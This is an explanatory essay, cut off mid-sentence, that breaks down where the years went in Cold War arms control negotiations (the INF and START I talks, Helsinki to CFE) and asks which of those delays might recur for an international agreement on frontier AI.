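# What Consumed the Years in Cold War Arms Control, and Which Delays Would Recur for AI

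## What are the two sequences, and how are their years counted?

Arms control is the effort by rival states to limit, cut or inspect their weapons by agreement. Most of its landmark treaties date from the Cold War, the contest between the United States and the Soviet Union that ran from the late 1940s to 1991, and they came slowly. The two governments set up a hotline, a direct communications link for emergencies, in June 1963. A little over 24 years later, in December 1987, they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In Europe, states from both camps promised in the Helsinki Final Act of August 1975 to notify one another of large military exercises. Limits on tanks, artillery and aircraft came a little over 15 years later, in the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE)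 of November 1990.

A sequence is a series of agreements between the same parties, and each interval runs from the first confidence-building measure to a binding limit. Confidence-building measures, such as a hotline or advance notice of an exercise, lower the risk of misunderstanding without limiting any weapons.

People who expect very capable AI within a few years have reason to ask where the time went in Cold War arms control, because an agreement that took as long as the INF Treaty would arrive long after the systems it aimed to limit. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) reviews 128 arms control agreements and describes military AI as "improving faster than any diplomatic process can track". *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) names the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) as perhaps the closest precedent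 for an agreement on frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems at a given time and the large-scale training that produces them. START took nine years to negotiate and three more to take effect. In September 2026, Washington and Beijing took what may be a first modest step, agreeing to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) classes these as confidence-building measures rather than arms control, because they restrain neither country and include no means of checking or enforcing compliance.

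### From the hotline to the INF Treaty

The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 pushed the American and Soviet governments to take the first steps. They signed the hotline memorandum on 20 June 1963, and it entered into force the same day, according to the text of the *Memorandum of Understanding* reproduced by FAS. According to NATO's chronology for 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators worked from 15 to 25 July on a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The three governments signed the treaty on 5 August, and it took effect on 10 October.

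In 1965 the bargaining moved to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. It opened for signature in 1968. Talks on the superpowers' long-range missiles, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), were due to begin that year, but the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed them until November 1969. In May 1972 they produced the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted defences against missiles, and an Interim Agreement that froze the number of missile launchers. A fuller treaty, SALT II, took until June 1979 and never entered into force.

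By then the Soviet Union had deployed a new missile, the SS-20, which was mobile, carried three warheads and could reach all of Western Europe. Rose Gottemoeller, later the chief American negotiator of the New START treaty, dates its first deployment to 1976 (Gottemoeller, in *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations*), while NTI's *Treaty on Elimination of Intermediate-Range and Shorter-Range Missiles Between USA and USSR* gives early 1977. In December 1979 NATO decided to offer talks and, at the same time, to prepare American missiles for deployment in Europe. The talks opened in Geneva on 30 November 1981 (encyclopedia entry *INF Treaty*), broke off for more than a year, and ended with the signing of the treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987.

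### From Helsinki to the CFE Treaty

Thirty-five states signed the Helsinki Final Act, whose slight military content consisted of notice of exercises and a few related courtesies. Separate negotiations on reducing troops in central Europe, the Mutual and Balanced Force Reduction (MBFR) talks, had opened in 1973 and were making no progress. The 35 states returned to military matters at a conference in Stockholm in 1984. The Stockholm Document of September 1986 widened the duty to give notice and, for the first time in this sequence, allowed inspectors to watch military activities from the ground and the air.

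In the same years the MBFR parties abandoned their old terms of reference and negotiated new ones, which became the mandate for the CFE talks. Those talks opened in March 1989 and finished in twenty months. The Helsinki and CFE parties were only loosely the same, because neutral countries such as Sweden and Switzerland signed at Helsinki but were not parties to the CFE Treaty. That treaty was among 22 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance.

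### The stages of an agreement

Governments must first decide to talk and then agree on the subject, which can itself require negotiation. In June 1967, at Glassboro, New Jersey, President Johnson proposed limits on missile defences to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin. By Gottemoeller's account, the Soviet side was baffled by the idea that limiting a defence could be a good thing. The two countries signed a treaty limiting missile defences five years later.

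The two sides then bargain over terms. Each delegation also bargains with its own government, because its instructions come out of the interagency process, in which the government's ministries and agencies argue over the national position. Either side can use linkage, refusing to settle one subject until the other side settles another. Once terms are agreed, negotiators draft the text. Much of it usually goes into protocols, which are detailed annexes on matters such as how inspectors will work or how crews will destroy a missile.

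The protocols are mostly for verification, which is how each party checks that the other is keeping the agreement. National technical means are a state's own satellites, radars and other sensors, which observe from outside the other's territory. On-site inspection sends one party's inspectors into the other's bases or factories. The choice between them affects what a treaty can limit. Gottemoeller explains that the START treaties counted missiles and launchers because these are easy to see by satellite, while warheads in storage cannot be seen that way.

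Signing a treaty ends the negotiation but does not make the treaty binding. Each state must then ratify it, which means formally consenting to be bound. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2022) explains that the president ratifies treaties for the United States after two-thirds of the senators present vote to consent, though people often say that the Senate ratifies them. Entry into force is the date on which the obligations begin to bind. A treaty between two states enters into force when they exchange their documents of ratification, and a treaty among many does so when a stated number of them have deposited theirs. The implementation period that follows is the time a treaty allows for reaching its limits. The INF Treaty allowed three years, and the Soviet Union eliminated its last declared SS-20 on 11 May 1991, three weeks before the deadline, according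 to the U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*.

Some agreements skip stages. The hotline memorandum was legally binding, but the president concluded it on his own authority as an executive agreement, with no vote in Congress. The Stockholm Document was only politically binding, so no legislature had to approve it. The signature years in the table below come from the Congressional Research Service's catalogue.

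| Agreement | Talks opened | Signed | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline memorandum | 1962 (draft proposals) | 20 June 1963 | 20 June 1963 |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | late 1950s; final round July 1963 | 5 August 1963 | 10 October 1963 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 |
| ABM Treaty and Interim Agreement (SALT I) | November 1969 | May 1972 | October 1972 |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty (limit on size of underground tests) | 1974 | July 1974 | December 1990 |
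| Helsinki Final Act | July 1973 | August 1975 | politically binding only |
| SALT II | November 1972 | June 1979 | never |
| Stockholm Document | January 1984 | September 1986 | politically binding only |
| INF Treaty | 30 November 1981 | 8 December 1987 | 1 June 1988 |
| CFE Treaty | March 1989 | November 1990 | 1992 |
| START I | June 1982 | July 1991 | 5 December 1994 |

The opening dates are the least certain, because governments make proposals for years before they meet and historians disagree about which meeting counts as the first.

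### What the 24 years measure

Negotiations took up six of the 24 years between 1963 and the INF Treaty, and the weapon that prompted them did not exist at the start of that period. The Soviet Union already had older missiles of similar range, the SS-4 and SS-5, so a treaty on the whole class was conceivable in principle. But no government was seeking one then, and it makes little sense to count the time before anyone set that goal as delay.

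The length of a sequence also depends on where one places its ends. *Hot Line Agreement Entered Into Force*, by KAS, a German political foundation, traces the hotline to disarmament discussions that began in 1954, and a count from there to the INF Treaty gives 33 years. Changing the end point has a larger effect. The test ban came 46 days after the hotline and was a binding limit on testing, though not on weapons. The ABM Treaty limited weapons less than nine years after the hotline. The INF Treaty of 1987 was the first to reduce nuclear arms, where earlier treaties had only capped them, and it brought inspectors onto missile bases. The nine-year count is therefore more relevant to someone who would accept an AI agreement that only froze the present position, and the 24-year count from the hotline to the INF Treaty is more relevant to someone who wants intrusive inspection and real cuts.

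A forecaster can also count from the start of formal talks, as Guest (2023) does in *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries*. Guest considers a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China to restrict large AI training runs, which would need some way of monitoring compute, the chips and computing capacity that train and run AI systems. As one guide to how long such an agreement might take to negotiate, Guest uses the strategic nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow, which took an average of 3.4 years from the start of formal negotiations to signature. That figure and the 24 years draw on much of the same history. Guest's count excludes the time before the parties agreed to talk and the time after signature. The negotiations also varied widely in length, as SALT I took two and a half years and START I took nine.

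To find out what took up the longer interval, one divides it at dated events, such as an invasion, a walkout or a change of leader, and assigns each stretch to its limiting cause. The limiting cause is the obstacle that would have stopped an agreement at the time even if every other obstacle had been removed. Identifying it requires judging what would otherwise have happened, and the record often supports two different judgements.

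SALT II shows why it can be hard to identify a single limiting cause. President Carter withdrew the treaty from the Senate after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979. Gottemoeller says that the treaty never took effect because of the invasion, but also that Carter was already facing an uphill battle for the votes. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Arms Control in the Cold War* describes heavy criticism before the invasion, which it treats as the final straw. Even with a friendly Senate, Carter would probably have had to shelve the treaty after the invasion. Without the invasion, the Senate might have rejected it anyway. If so, either obstacle was enough to stop the treaty, and attributing the delay to only one understates the other.

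The method can also mislead by implying that removing the limiting cause would have saved the whole stretch, when the next obstacle might have caused a delay almost as long. It also leaves out work done while a treaty was out of reach, so some years spent on that work look lost. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's account, negotiating during the 1970s produced a small community of experts on each side who worked out the terms, definitions and "counting rules" on which the treaties of the Reagan and Gorbachev years relied.

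A deeper objection is that a sequence imposes a direction on events that the participants did not see. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the agreements of 1963, 1968 and 1972 were largely joint superpower responses to problems of the time: a possible German bomb, the spread of nuclear weapons to new states, and restless allies in both blocs. On that reading, the test ban did its job in 1963 and should not be treated as the first step toward a missile treaty. The objection does not change the count of 24 years, but it means "delay" is sometimes the wrong word for them. Both sequences also ended in a treaty, so they are poor evidence of how often such efforts fail.

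### Being in talks and making progress

Despite the long gaps between treaties, the two countries spent only about five years not negotiating between 1969 and 1991, according to Sokov (2025) in *Lessons Learned and Not Learned from Cold War Arms Control Negotiations*. Sokov counts only periods when delegations met daily for weeks or months, long enough to ask questions and get answers, and excludes occasional one-day exchanges of formal statements. By the same standard, there were only about five years of negotiations in the three decades after 1991.

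Sokov gives no breakdown of the five years, but the dates above account for most of them. If only talks on limiting missiles count, the gap between the signing of SALT II and the opening of the INF talks lasted 29 months, apart from some preliminary discussions in the autumn of 1980. The break in 1983–85 lasted a little over 15 months, which brings the total to nearly four years. Sokov's count begins with SALT, so it leaves out the six years from the hotline to November 1969. In those years the two governments bargained over the test ban and the NPT but held no formal bilateral talks on limiting missiles. Adding them brings the time without such talks to roughly ten of the 24 years in the hotline-to-INF sequence.

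That still leaves some fourteen years in which delegations were negotiating, though they could be deadlocked. Talks on a test ban began in the late 1950s and continued, Sokov writes, with no prospect of progress. After the Cuban crisis both leaders wanted something to agree on, and because the talks were already under way, a treaty followed within months. Sokov concludes that governments should keep deadlocked talks alive. The test ban supports that, though the crisis changed the leaders' minds, and a new delegation might have reached a treaty in 1963 with a few more weeks. The MBFR talks fit the advice less well, since delegations met in Vienna for some fifteen years without producing a treaty, and the result came only after the parties had scrapped the mandate and started again under another name.

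## Where did the six years of the INF talks go?

The INF negotiation lasted 72 months and a week, from the opening in Geneva to the signing in Washington. The Soviet delegation walked out on 23 November 1983, after 24 months of talks. Talks resumed fifteen and a half months later, on 12 March 1985, and continued for nearly 33 more months.

The delegations were in session for less than half of the 72 months. In the first phase they met for six rounds of about two months each, with formal meetings on Tuesday and Thursday mornings, according to Bohlen, Burns and colleagues (2012), in *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces*, a history by former American officials. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Overview of the INF Negotiations* (1988), a staff paper prepared for the Senate, gives the dates of every later round, and these add up to about nineteen months. Ministers and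 experts sometimes met between rounds. But once both governments wanted a treaty, in April 1987, they opened a round with no closing date that lasted seven and a half months.

### November 1981 to November 1983

President Reagan announced the American position, the "zero option", twelve days before the talks began. The United States would cancel the 572 missiles it planned to place in Europe from late 1983 (108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles) if the Soviet Union dismantled its SS-20s, SS-4s and SS-5s. An American draft treaty of February 1982 applied the ban worldwide and added limits on missiles with ranges of 500 to 1,000 kilometres. The Soviet side proposed instead that each alliance cut its missiles and aircraft in Europe to 600 by 1985 and 300 by 1990. Because the Soviet count for the West included British and French forces, the proposal would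 have left no room for the new American missiles.

Four disputes continued throughout the two years. Moscow wanted to count British and French missiles, but Washington refused to discuss them in a treaty between two countries. Moscow also wanted to limit aircraft that could carry nuclear bombs, which NATO needed for conventional war. Washington wanted the limits to apply worldwide, because crews could drive SS-20s back from Asia, but Moscow would discuss only Europe. The two sides also disagreed about the range of the Pershing II. Soviet negotiators put it at about 2,400 kilometres, enough to reach Moscow from West Germany, and the Americans put it at no more than 1,800.

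Settling any one of these would not have produced a treaty, because every Soviet proposal in the period would have left a large SS-20 force in Europe and no new American missiles. In March 1983 the Americans offered to accept any equal number of warheads between zero and 572. When the Soviet delegates would not name a figure, the Americans suggested several between 50 and 450, and the Soviets rejected them all. Washington and Moscow had also both rejected a private compromise that Paul Nitze, the chief American negotiator, sketched in 1982.

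Bohlen and colleagues attribute the Soviet stance to the mass protests then under way in Western Europe. There was a fair chance that the five countries due to host the American missiles would refuse them, so Moscow had little reason to make concessions to keep them out. The American side was not pushing hard for a deal either. Some officials backed the zero option because they thought the Soviet Union would never accept it. In a memoir in the Foreign Service Journal (2012), an American who worked on the talks calls them "ritualized time-fillers" and likens the zero option to offering a bucket of ashes for a bucket of diamonds, since the American missiles did not yet exist. These accounts of Soviet motives are American, but they fit the Soviet offers.

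The main cause of delay in these 24 months was therefore that Moscow expected to stop the missiles without a treaty. Some useful work continued. A group of experts met weekly for more than a year to compare data on aircraft. It reached only preliminary conclusions, but it kept the subject away from the chief negotiators, and the Soviet side dropped the issue in October 1985.

### The walkout

The Soviet delegation stayed in Geneva when the first cruise missiles reached Britain in November 1983, but left when the first Pershing IIs reached West Germany. Reagan said the same day that the United States was willing to resume the talks at once (Reagan Library, 1983). The breakdown spread to other negotiations. The Christian Science Monitor's *Arms control chronology* (1984) records that the talks on long-range missiles ended their session on 8 December with no date set for another, and that the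 talks on troops in central Europe did the same a week later but resumed in the spring.

On 22 November 1984, one day short of a year after the walkout, the two governments agreed to negotiate again. Neither had rethought its position on INF in the meantime. The United States had 102 missiles in place by the end of 1984, and that year the Soviet Union began work on more than ten new SS-20 bases, more than in any previous year. The two governments argued about the agenda. Reagan had begun the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on missile defences, and Moscow wanted to stop it. In June 1984 the Soviet government proposed talks on weapons in space. Washington accepted but said it would also use them to discuss how to restart the missile talks, and Moscow then set conditions that the Americans would not meet. The State Department's documentary history of the period names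 SDI as a major point of contention.

On 7 and 8 January 1985, the American secretary of state, George Shultz, and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, agreed to hold one negotiation with three parallel groups, for long-range missiles, INF and space. The delegations met nine weeks later. The refusal to talk had therefore taken about twelve of the fifteen and a half months, and arranging talks that both sides had already accepted took the other three and a half. The Soviet decision to return came before Mikhail Gorbachev became leader on 11 March, the day before the first meeting.

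### Four Soviet concessions

The arms control agency judged that the two sides were no closer in March 1985 than at the walkout, and the Soviet position hardened that summer. It then changed in four steps over nearly 22 months.

The first concerned the British and French forces. Visiting Paris in early October 1985, Gorbachev offered London and Paris separate negotiations and said that an INF agreement need not wait for the other two subjects. Bohlen and colleagues treat this as the moment when Moscow dropped its old demand. The demand lasted much longer in Geneva, where Soviet negotiators asked again on 10 October for enough SS-20s to match the British and French forces. Four days later they offered to let the United States keep 100 to 120 cruise missiles in Europe for a limited period, the first time they had accepted any. In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed removing all Soviet and American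 missiles of this class from Europe, on condition that Britain and France did not build up their own forces.

The Soviet Union informally dropped its condition about British and French forces in August 1986. General Chervov of the Soviet defence ministry asked Maynard Glitman, who had succeeded Nitze, whether Washington could accept 100 on each side in Europe. Glitman asked whether the British and French were now out of it, and Chervov said they were, according to Glitman's oral history for ADST, an American archive of diplomats' recollections. The Soviet delegation formally dropped the demand on 25 September, almost a year after the announcement in Paris. In the view of Bohlen and colleagues, the Soviet Union was by then giving up little, because its long-range missiles could deter Britain and France as well as the United States. Gorbachev also wanted calmer relations with the West while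 he reformed the economy.

The second step came at Reykjavik, where Reagan and Gorbachev met on 11 and 12 October 1986. They agreed in principle that each country would keep 100 warheads, the Soviet ones in Asia and the American ones on American territory, with none in Europe. Each SS-20 carried three warheads, so the Soviet Union could keep 33 of the missiles. It had at least 396 launchers for them in early 1985. Gorbachev also accepted an exchange of data and some on-site inspection. Glitman had prepared for 100 warheads in Europe and was surprised by the agreement on zero. Gorbachev then made the whole bargain depend on confining SDI research to the laboratory, which Reagan refused.

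For the next four and a half months the two sides had the outline of an INF agreement but could not conclude it. Moscow's linkage of INF to missile defence plainly held them up. It had already imposed and dropped this linkage several times. The arms control agency counts "at least" four changes between 1985 and 1987. Glitman counts more, because he reads Gorbachev's January 1986 proposal as a return to linkage, while the agency calls it ambiguous.

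In the third step, Gorbachev cut the link for good on 28 February 1987. Soviet documents published by the National Security Archive (2019), a research institute in Washington, show why. Earlier that month, a group of prominent Americans, including Henry Kissinger, had told the chief of the Soviet general staff that there would be no progress while Moscow kept the subjects in one package. On 25 February, Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev wrote a memorandum in favour of separating them. His arguments were mainly political and had little to do with Soviet security. He wrote that the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened Reagan and that, with two years of the presidency left, only a large initiative would bring Washington to an agreement. The Soviet Union was also about to resume nuclear tests, and he argued that a striking offer would limit the damage to its reputation in Europe. The Politburo,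 the Soviet Union's top decision-making body, approved the change the next day.

Two issues remained, the 100 warheads on each side and the shorter-range missiles. On 14 April 1987 Gorbachev offered Shultz the elimination of all shorter-range missiles worldwide. Shultz had to consult the allies, which took two months, and NATO's foreign ministers agreed on 12 June. On the 100 warheads, the Americans argued that a complete ban would be easier to check. Glitman also told the Soviet negotiators that keeping SS-20s in Asia undermined Gorbachev's attempts to improve relations there. On 17 June Chervov told Glitman over lunch that Moscow might give up both classes everywhere if the Americans destroyed their missiles rather than converting them for other uses. Gorbachev took the fourth step on 22 July, when he agreed to eliminate both classes worldwide in an interview with the Indonesian newspaper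 *Merdeka*. The Soviet delegation confirmed it the next day.

The National Security Archive attributes part of this delay to the United States. It argues that Gorbachev had already offered both zeros in April, and that Shultz failed to grasp the offer because his instructions did not cover it. That is hard to reconcile with the draft treaty that the Soviet delegation presented on 27 April, which still kept the 100 warheads. The criticism does hold for the shorter-range missiles, since Gorbachev made that offer in April and NATO was not ready for it.

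The terms of July 1987 were close to what Reagan had proposed in 1981, and went further on shorter-range missiles, which the 1982 draft had only limited. In between, American negotiators had offered to settle for much less. They proposed an equal ceiling of 420 warheads in November 1983, 140 launchers each in Europe in November 1985 and 100 warheads each in Europe in September 1986. The Soviet side moved past each of these compromises to the original proposal. This suggests that the six years did not go mainly to bargaining over terms, which would be expected to end somewhere between the opening positions. The Soviet side had wanted above all to keep the new American missiles out of Europe, and the treaty did remove them, but Washington had been offering that exchange since before the first meeting.

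### The endgame

The treaty was signed only 138 days after the Soviet acceptance of 23 July. On 17 September Shultz and the new Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, announced an agreement in principle and said that their leaders would sign the treaty at a summit that autumn. Bohlen and colleagues call the summit a forcing event and describe negotiators working almost around the clock for two months to meet it. Gorbachev withheld a date when he met Shultz on 23 October, hoping for movement on long-range missiles, then offered the first ten days of December in a letter of 28 October. Reagan announced the summit on 30 October, which gave the delegations a firm deadline less than six weeks away.

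Most of the remaining work was on verification, which came last largely because the Soviet side had postponed it. When the Americans proposed inspection measures in February 1986, Soviet negotiators called them premature. That June they turned down a separate working group on verification because they wanted to agree on the limits first. They did not explain their own ideas in any detail until the second half of June 1987. If the two sides had worked on verification alongside the limits from early 1986, they might have finished some weeks or months sooner, though they would have been designing inspections for a treaty that still allowed some missiles.

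The American team had also slowed itself down. In a second part of the ADST oral history, Glitman describes a cycle of "nightmare, dream, nightmare, dream". The nightmare came when an official asked how inspectors could be sure that the other side was really destroying its missiles, and imagined a way to cheat. The dream was a new measure to prevent it. By the next day someone had found a way around the new measure, and the cycle began again. Nobody was willing to say that a rule was the best they could get, so the team settled nothing.

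The added measures had a second drawback, because every right the Americans claimed in Soviet factories would also apply to American ones. Colonel Bob Linhard of the National Security Council staff called this the "Fruit Loops problem", after the breakfast cereal. The American proposal had grown so broad that Soviet inspectors could have demanded entry to a Kellogg's plant to check for missile production. Some of this breadth was deliberate. According to the Foreign Service Journal, officials who wanted no treaty argued for inspections "anywhere, anytime" because such inspections were unrealistic.

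The worldwide ban removed much of this difficulty. Inspectors enforcing a limit must count every missile, whereas under a total ban a single missile is a violation. After July the American government weighed its demand to inspect any suspect site against having to let Soviet inspectors into sensitive plants and private property at home, and dropped the demand. The two sides also agreed to destroy the missiles within three years instead of the five Moscow had wanted, which allowed them to ban production and test flights from the start.

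Then, in October, the Soviet side disclosed that the first stage of the SS-20 looked almost the same as that of the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty did not cover. Both came out of the same plant at Votkinsk. An inspector at the gate could not easily tell a legal missile from a banned one, and Bohlen and colleagues think the treaty would have failed if the negotiators had not found a solution. The two sides agreed that thirty American inspectors would live at Votkinsk and watch everything that left. Inspectors could open eight missile canisters a year and measure the stage inside. Six times a year, at American request, Soviet crews would open the roofs of SS-25 garages and bring out the missiles for satellites to see. In return, mostly for symmetry, Soviet inspectors would watch a plant at Magna, Utah.

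Inspectors still needed a way to check the canisters that would not be opened. Glitman suggested, half in jest, an X-ray machine. A scientist on the team answered that anything strong enough to see through the casing would "cook everything between Votkinsk and the Urals". The negotiators wrote a right to use such imaging into the treaty anyway, though no suitable machine existed, and left engineers to build one after the signing. The risk was limited because the right to open canisters already gave inspectors a fair sample.

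Near the end, Glitman reported to Washington that the text still had 120 brackets, which negotiators put around words that one side has not accepted. Many of these disagreements were linked, so settling one could remove ten. The last serious dispute was over which containers inspectors could open. The Soviet side wanted its inspectors to look inside any container big enough for the smallest stage of a Pershing, but would not let Americans open one that could hold the smallest stage of an SS-20. The night before the flight to Washington, Glitman walked out of the meeting, the Soviet negotiator Alexey Obukhov followed to ask what was wrong, and they settled it quickly. The Soviet delegation had handed over the last of its missile data on 2 December, six days before the signing ceremony. The two teams initialled some of the annexes on the plane.

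### Months by cause

The table gives each stretch of the 72 months one limiting cause, in rounded figures.

| Period | Months | Limiting cause |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 to November 1983 | 24 | Moscow expected to stop the American missiles without a treaty |
| November 1983 to November 1984 | 12 | Soviet refusal to resume; dispute over whether to include missile defence |
| November 1984 to March 1985 | 3½ | Arranging the new talks |
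| March 1985 to October 1986 | 19 | Soviet demands over British and French forces and American missiles in Europe |
| October 1986 to February 1987 | 4½ | Linkage to missile defence |
| February to July 1987 | 5 | Shorter-range missiles and those in Asia, including two months of NATO consultation |
| July to December 1987 | 4½ | Verification, exchange of data and drafting |

By this count, the delegations spent about 47 months in a negotiation that could not succeed until Moscow changed its position, and the two governments spent another 15.5 months not negotiating. Finding and drafting terms took up at most the last 9.5 months. The 19-month entry is the least certain, because real bargaining over numbers took place in August and September 1986. Counting those two months as time spent finding terms would not change the proportions much.

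### Did the waiting produce the treaty?

The table counts the first 24 months as delay. Many of the participants would call them preparation, because in their view the American missiles brought the Soviet Union to agree, and the missiles were not ready until the end of 1983. NATO's plan needed more than three years for the Americans to develop and build the missiles and for the allies to prepare the bases. Glitman holds that the Soviet side would concede nothing until NATO had shown that it could deploy them. Bohlen and colleagues agree that the talks would have gone differently without the missiles, and a history of the inspections hosted by the Federation of American Scientists credits the deployments and Gorbachev's selection as Soviet leader with reviving the negotiation.

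There is Soviet evidence for this too. A Pershing II could reach its targets in the Soviet Union in under 15 minutes, and Gorbachev wrote in his memoirs that the treaty removed "a pistol held to our head" (Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, 2021, *The INF Treaty of 1987*). When Gromyko met Shultz in January 1985, he no longer asked for the missiles to be removed before talks could begin. The Foreign Service Journal goes further, saying that Moscow came back only when every host country had accepted its missiles. The arms control agency's figures contradict that, since Belgium and the Netherlands had none at the end of 1984, after the Soviet Union had agreed to talk.

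The deployments explain the Soviet return to Geneva better than they explain the concessions. Nearly two years passed between the arrival of the first Pershing IIs and the first real movement in the talks, and a new Soviet leader took over in between. Yakovlev cited American politics and European opinion when he argued for cutting the link between an INF agreement and missile defence. In Asia the United States had no missiles to trade, and Glitman, after looking for leverage there, concluded that Gorbachev's own diplomacy had forced the Soviet change of position. The American missiles appear to have been necessary for the treaty that emerged, but not sufficient without a different Soviet leadership.

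If that is right, the 24 months before the walkout no longer count as avoidable delay, while the 48 months after it still do. But the deployments were necessary only to get the terms the West eventually won. In October 1983 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, offered to cut the SS-20s in Europe to about 140 launchers if the United States deployed no missiles there and Britain and France accepted limits on new forces. The West could have explored a treaty along those lines before the first Pershing II arrived. It refused because it would not accept a Soviet monopoly, and over the next four years it obtained the removal of those 140 launchers, the launchers in Asia and the shorter-range missiles, with inspections to verify it.

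## Why did START I take nine years to negotiate?

President George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed START I on 31 July 1991, 109 months after the talks opened. Almost 58 of those months came after Reagan and Gorbachev settled the treaty's two main ceilings at Reykjavik in October 1986, which were 1,600 launchers and bombers and 6,000 counted warheads on each side. The treaty covered strategic weapons, meaning those that can reach one superpower from the other: intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), submarine-launched ballistic missiles and heavy bombers. Moscow and Washington finished the INF Treaty in under five months from the equivalent point, when they had agreed which missiles to abolish.

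### The two totals

The American opening proposal, on 29 June 1982, would have cut each side to 5,000 warheads on ballistic missiles. No more than 2,500 of these could be on ICBMs, and no more than 110 of the missiles could be "heavy", which in practice meant the Soviet SS-18. Limits on bombers would come in a second phase, according to FAS's *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) Chronology*. Leaving bombers until later suited Washington. Linton Brooks, the last of six American chief negotiators, recalled in PIR Center's *Interview with Ambassador Linton Brooks within «Oral History of Nuclear Nonproliferation» Project* (2023) that American officials generally saw bombers as an advantage for their side. The chronology lists no agreed step in the next seventeen months. The talks then stopped for fifteen months, as did the INF talks.

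When the talks resumed in March 1985, Soviet negotiators demanded limits on SDI before they would discuss cuts. The two sides' numbers still converged within months. In September 1985 Moscow proposed a ceiling of 6,000 warheads. The American proposal of 1 November allowed 4,500 warheads on ballistic missiles and 1,500 air-launched cruise missiles, also 6,000 in total, and its separate limits on missiles and bombers added up to between 1,600 and 1,800. Both sides then proposed higher interim warhead totals (8,000 from Moscow, 7,500 from Washington) before returning to 6,000 at Reykjavik. Bargaining over the totals for warheads and for missiles and bombers took a little over a year.

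### Missile defence

At Reykjavik, Gorbachev applied his condition about SDI to both the strategic cuts and INF, and he kept it on START for 31 months after dropping it for INF. The Soviet draft treaty of July 1987 contained both ceilings but made them depend on a separate accord limiting tests and deployment of defences in space. At the Washington summit that December, the leaders left their disagreement about the ABM Treaty unresolved but agreed on further limits of 4,900 warheads on ballistic missiles and 1,540 warheads on 154 heavy missiles.

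The Soviet Union stopped making START conditional on a defence and space agreement when Shevardnadze met the new American secretary of state, James Baker, in Wyoming on 22 and 23 September 1989. Shevardnadze indicated that Moscow might still withdraw from START if the United States broke the ABM Treaty. Brooks thinks Gorbachev had concluded that he could not stop SDI but could get START, which would free money and talent for the Soviet economy. The parallel talks on defence and space continued, but Brooks says the American negotiator's job there was to make sure nothing happened. The two sides were supposed to return to the subject after signing START but never did.

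By the strict test of a limiting cause, linkage accounts for the 35 months between the Reykjavik and Wyoming meetings, because Moscow would not have signed while it lasted. But the American draft of May 1987 also banned mobile missiles, which the Soviet Union had already built, and Baker withdrew that demand at the same Wyoming meeting. Either dispute could have stopped the treaty. The change of American president also paused the talks, which resumed only in June 1989, after Bush had reviewed the policy. Once linkage was gone, the two sides still needed 22 months to finish. If Gorbachev had dropped it for START in early 1987, as he did for INF, he would have done so 31 months earlier, but the treaty would probably have come sooner by far less than that.

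### What the ceilings left open

A ceiling of 6,000 warheads means little until both sides agree on how to count them. The number of warheads on a missile is fairly stable, but a bomber's load can change with every flight. At Reykjavik, the two sides agreed to count a bomber without long-range cruise missiles as a single warhead, whatever it carried. Brooks says that Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev suggested the rule and the Americans accepted instantly. The Americans argued that bombers are unsuited to a first strike and had to get past Soviet air defences, which Brooks now calls "a self-serving argument, obviously".

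Agreeing on how to count bombers with cruise missiles took until May 1990. Baker and Shevardnadze then agreed that each of the first 150 American bombers could carry up to 20 missiles and would count as 10 warheads, while each of the first 210 Soviet bombers could carry up to 12 and would count as 8. Fully loaded, those 150 American bombers would carry 3,000 missiles but count as 1,500 warheads. The signed text has 180 Soviet bombers instead of 210, so the two sides reopened at least part of this agreement before signing.

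The haggling over counting rules was substantive, because the rules determined how deep the cuts went. In November 1985 Reagan and Gorbachev endorsed a 50 per cent reduction in nuclear arms. By FAS's figures, the treaty cut strategic warheads by 25 to 35 per cent, and the discount for bombers probably explains much of the difference.

Nuclear cruise missiles on ships and submarines were another gap. Reagan and Gorbachev had agreed to limit them separately, and the 1987 Soviet draft proposed allowing 400 on submarines. In May 1990 ministers settled on 880 for each side in a politically binding agreement outside the treaty, and none of the treaty's inspections covered them.

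The American position on mobile ICBMs kept changing. Washington proposed a ban in November 1985 because mobile missiles were hard to verify, offered a year later to allow them if they could be verified, and went back to a ban in its 1987 draft. In 1988 the two sides agreed that mobile missiles, if allowed, would normally stay in restricted areas. In 1989 Secretary of State Baker withdrew the proposed ban on the condition that Congress pay for American mobile missiles. According to the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1989–1992, Volume XXXI, START I, 1989–1991*, two senior senators warned Bush in February 1990 that Congress would not keep funding them without a major arms control breakthrough. The next month Bush proposed eliminating mobile missiles with multiple warheads. At the June 1990 summit, the two sides instead agreed to allow up to 1,100 warheads on mobile ICBMs of all kinds.

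Three technical subjects were so entangled that the negotiators could not easily close one without the others. Throw-weight is the load that a missile can send towards its targets. The Soviet total was roughly three times the American one, and a missile with lifting power to spare could take more warheads later. The treaty therefore uses throw-weight in its counting rules. It gives each existing type of missile a fixed number of warheads. For a new type, the number is the largest that the missile has carried in a flight test. A country could get round that by testing a big missile with a single warhead, so the treaty also sets a minimum, which applies to new missiles with one warhead and to some with several. The minimum is the whole number just below

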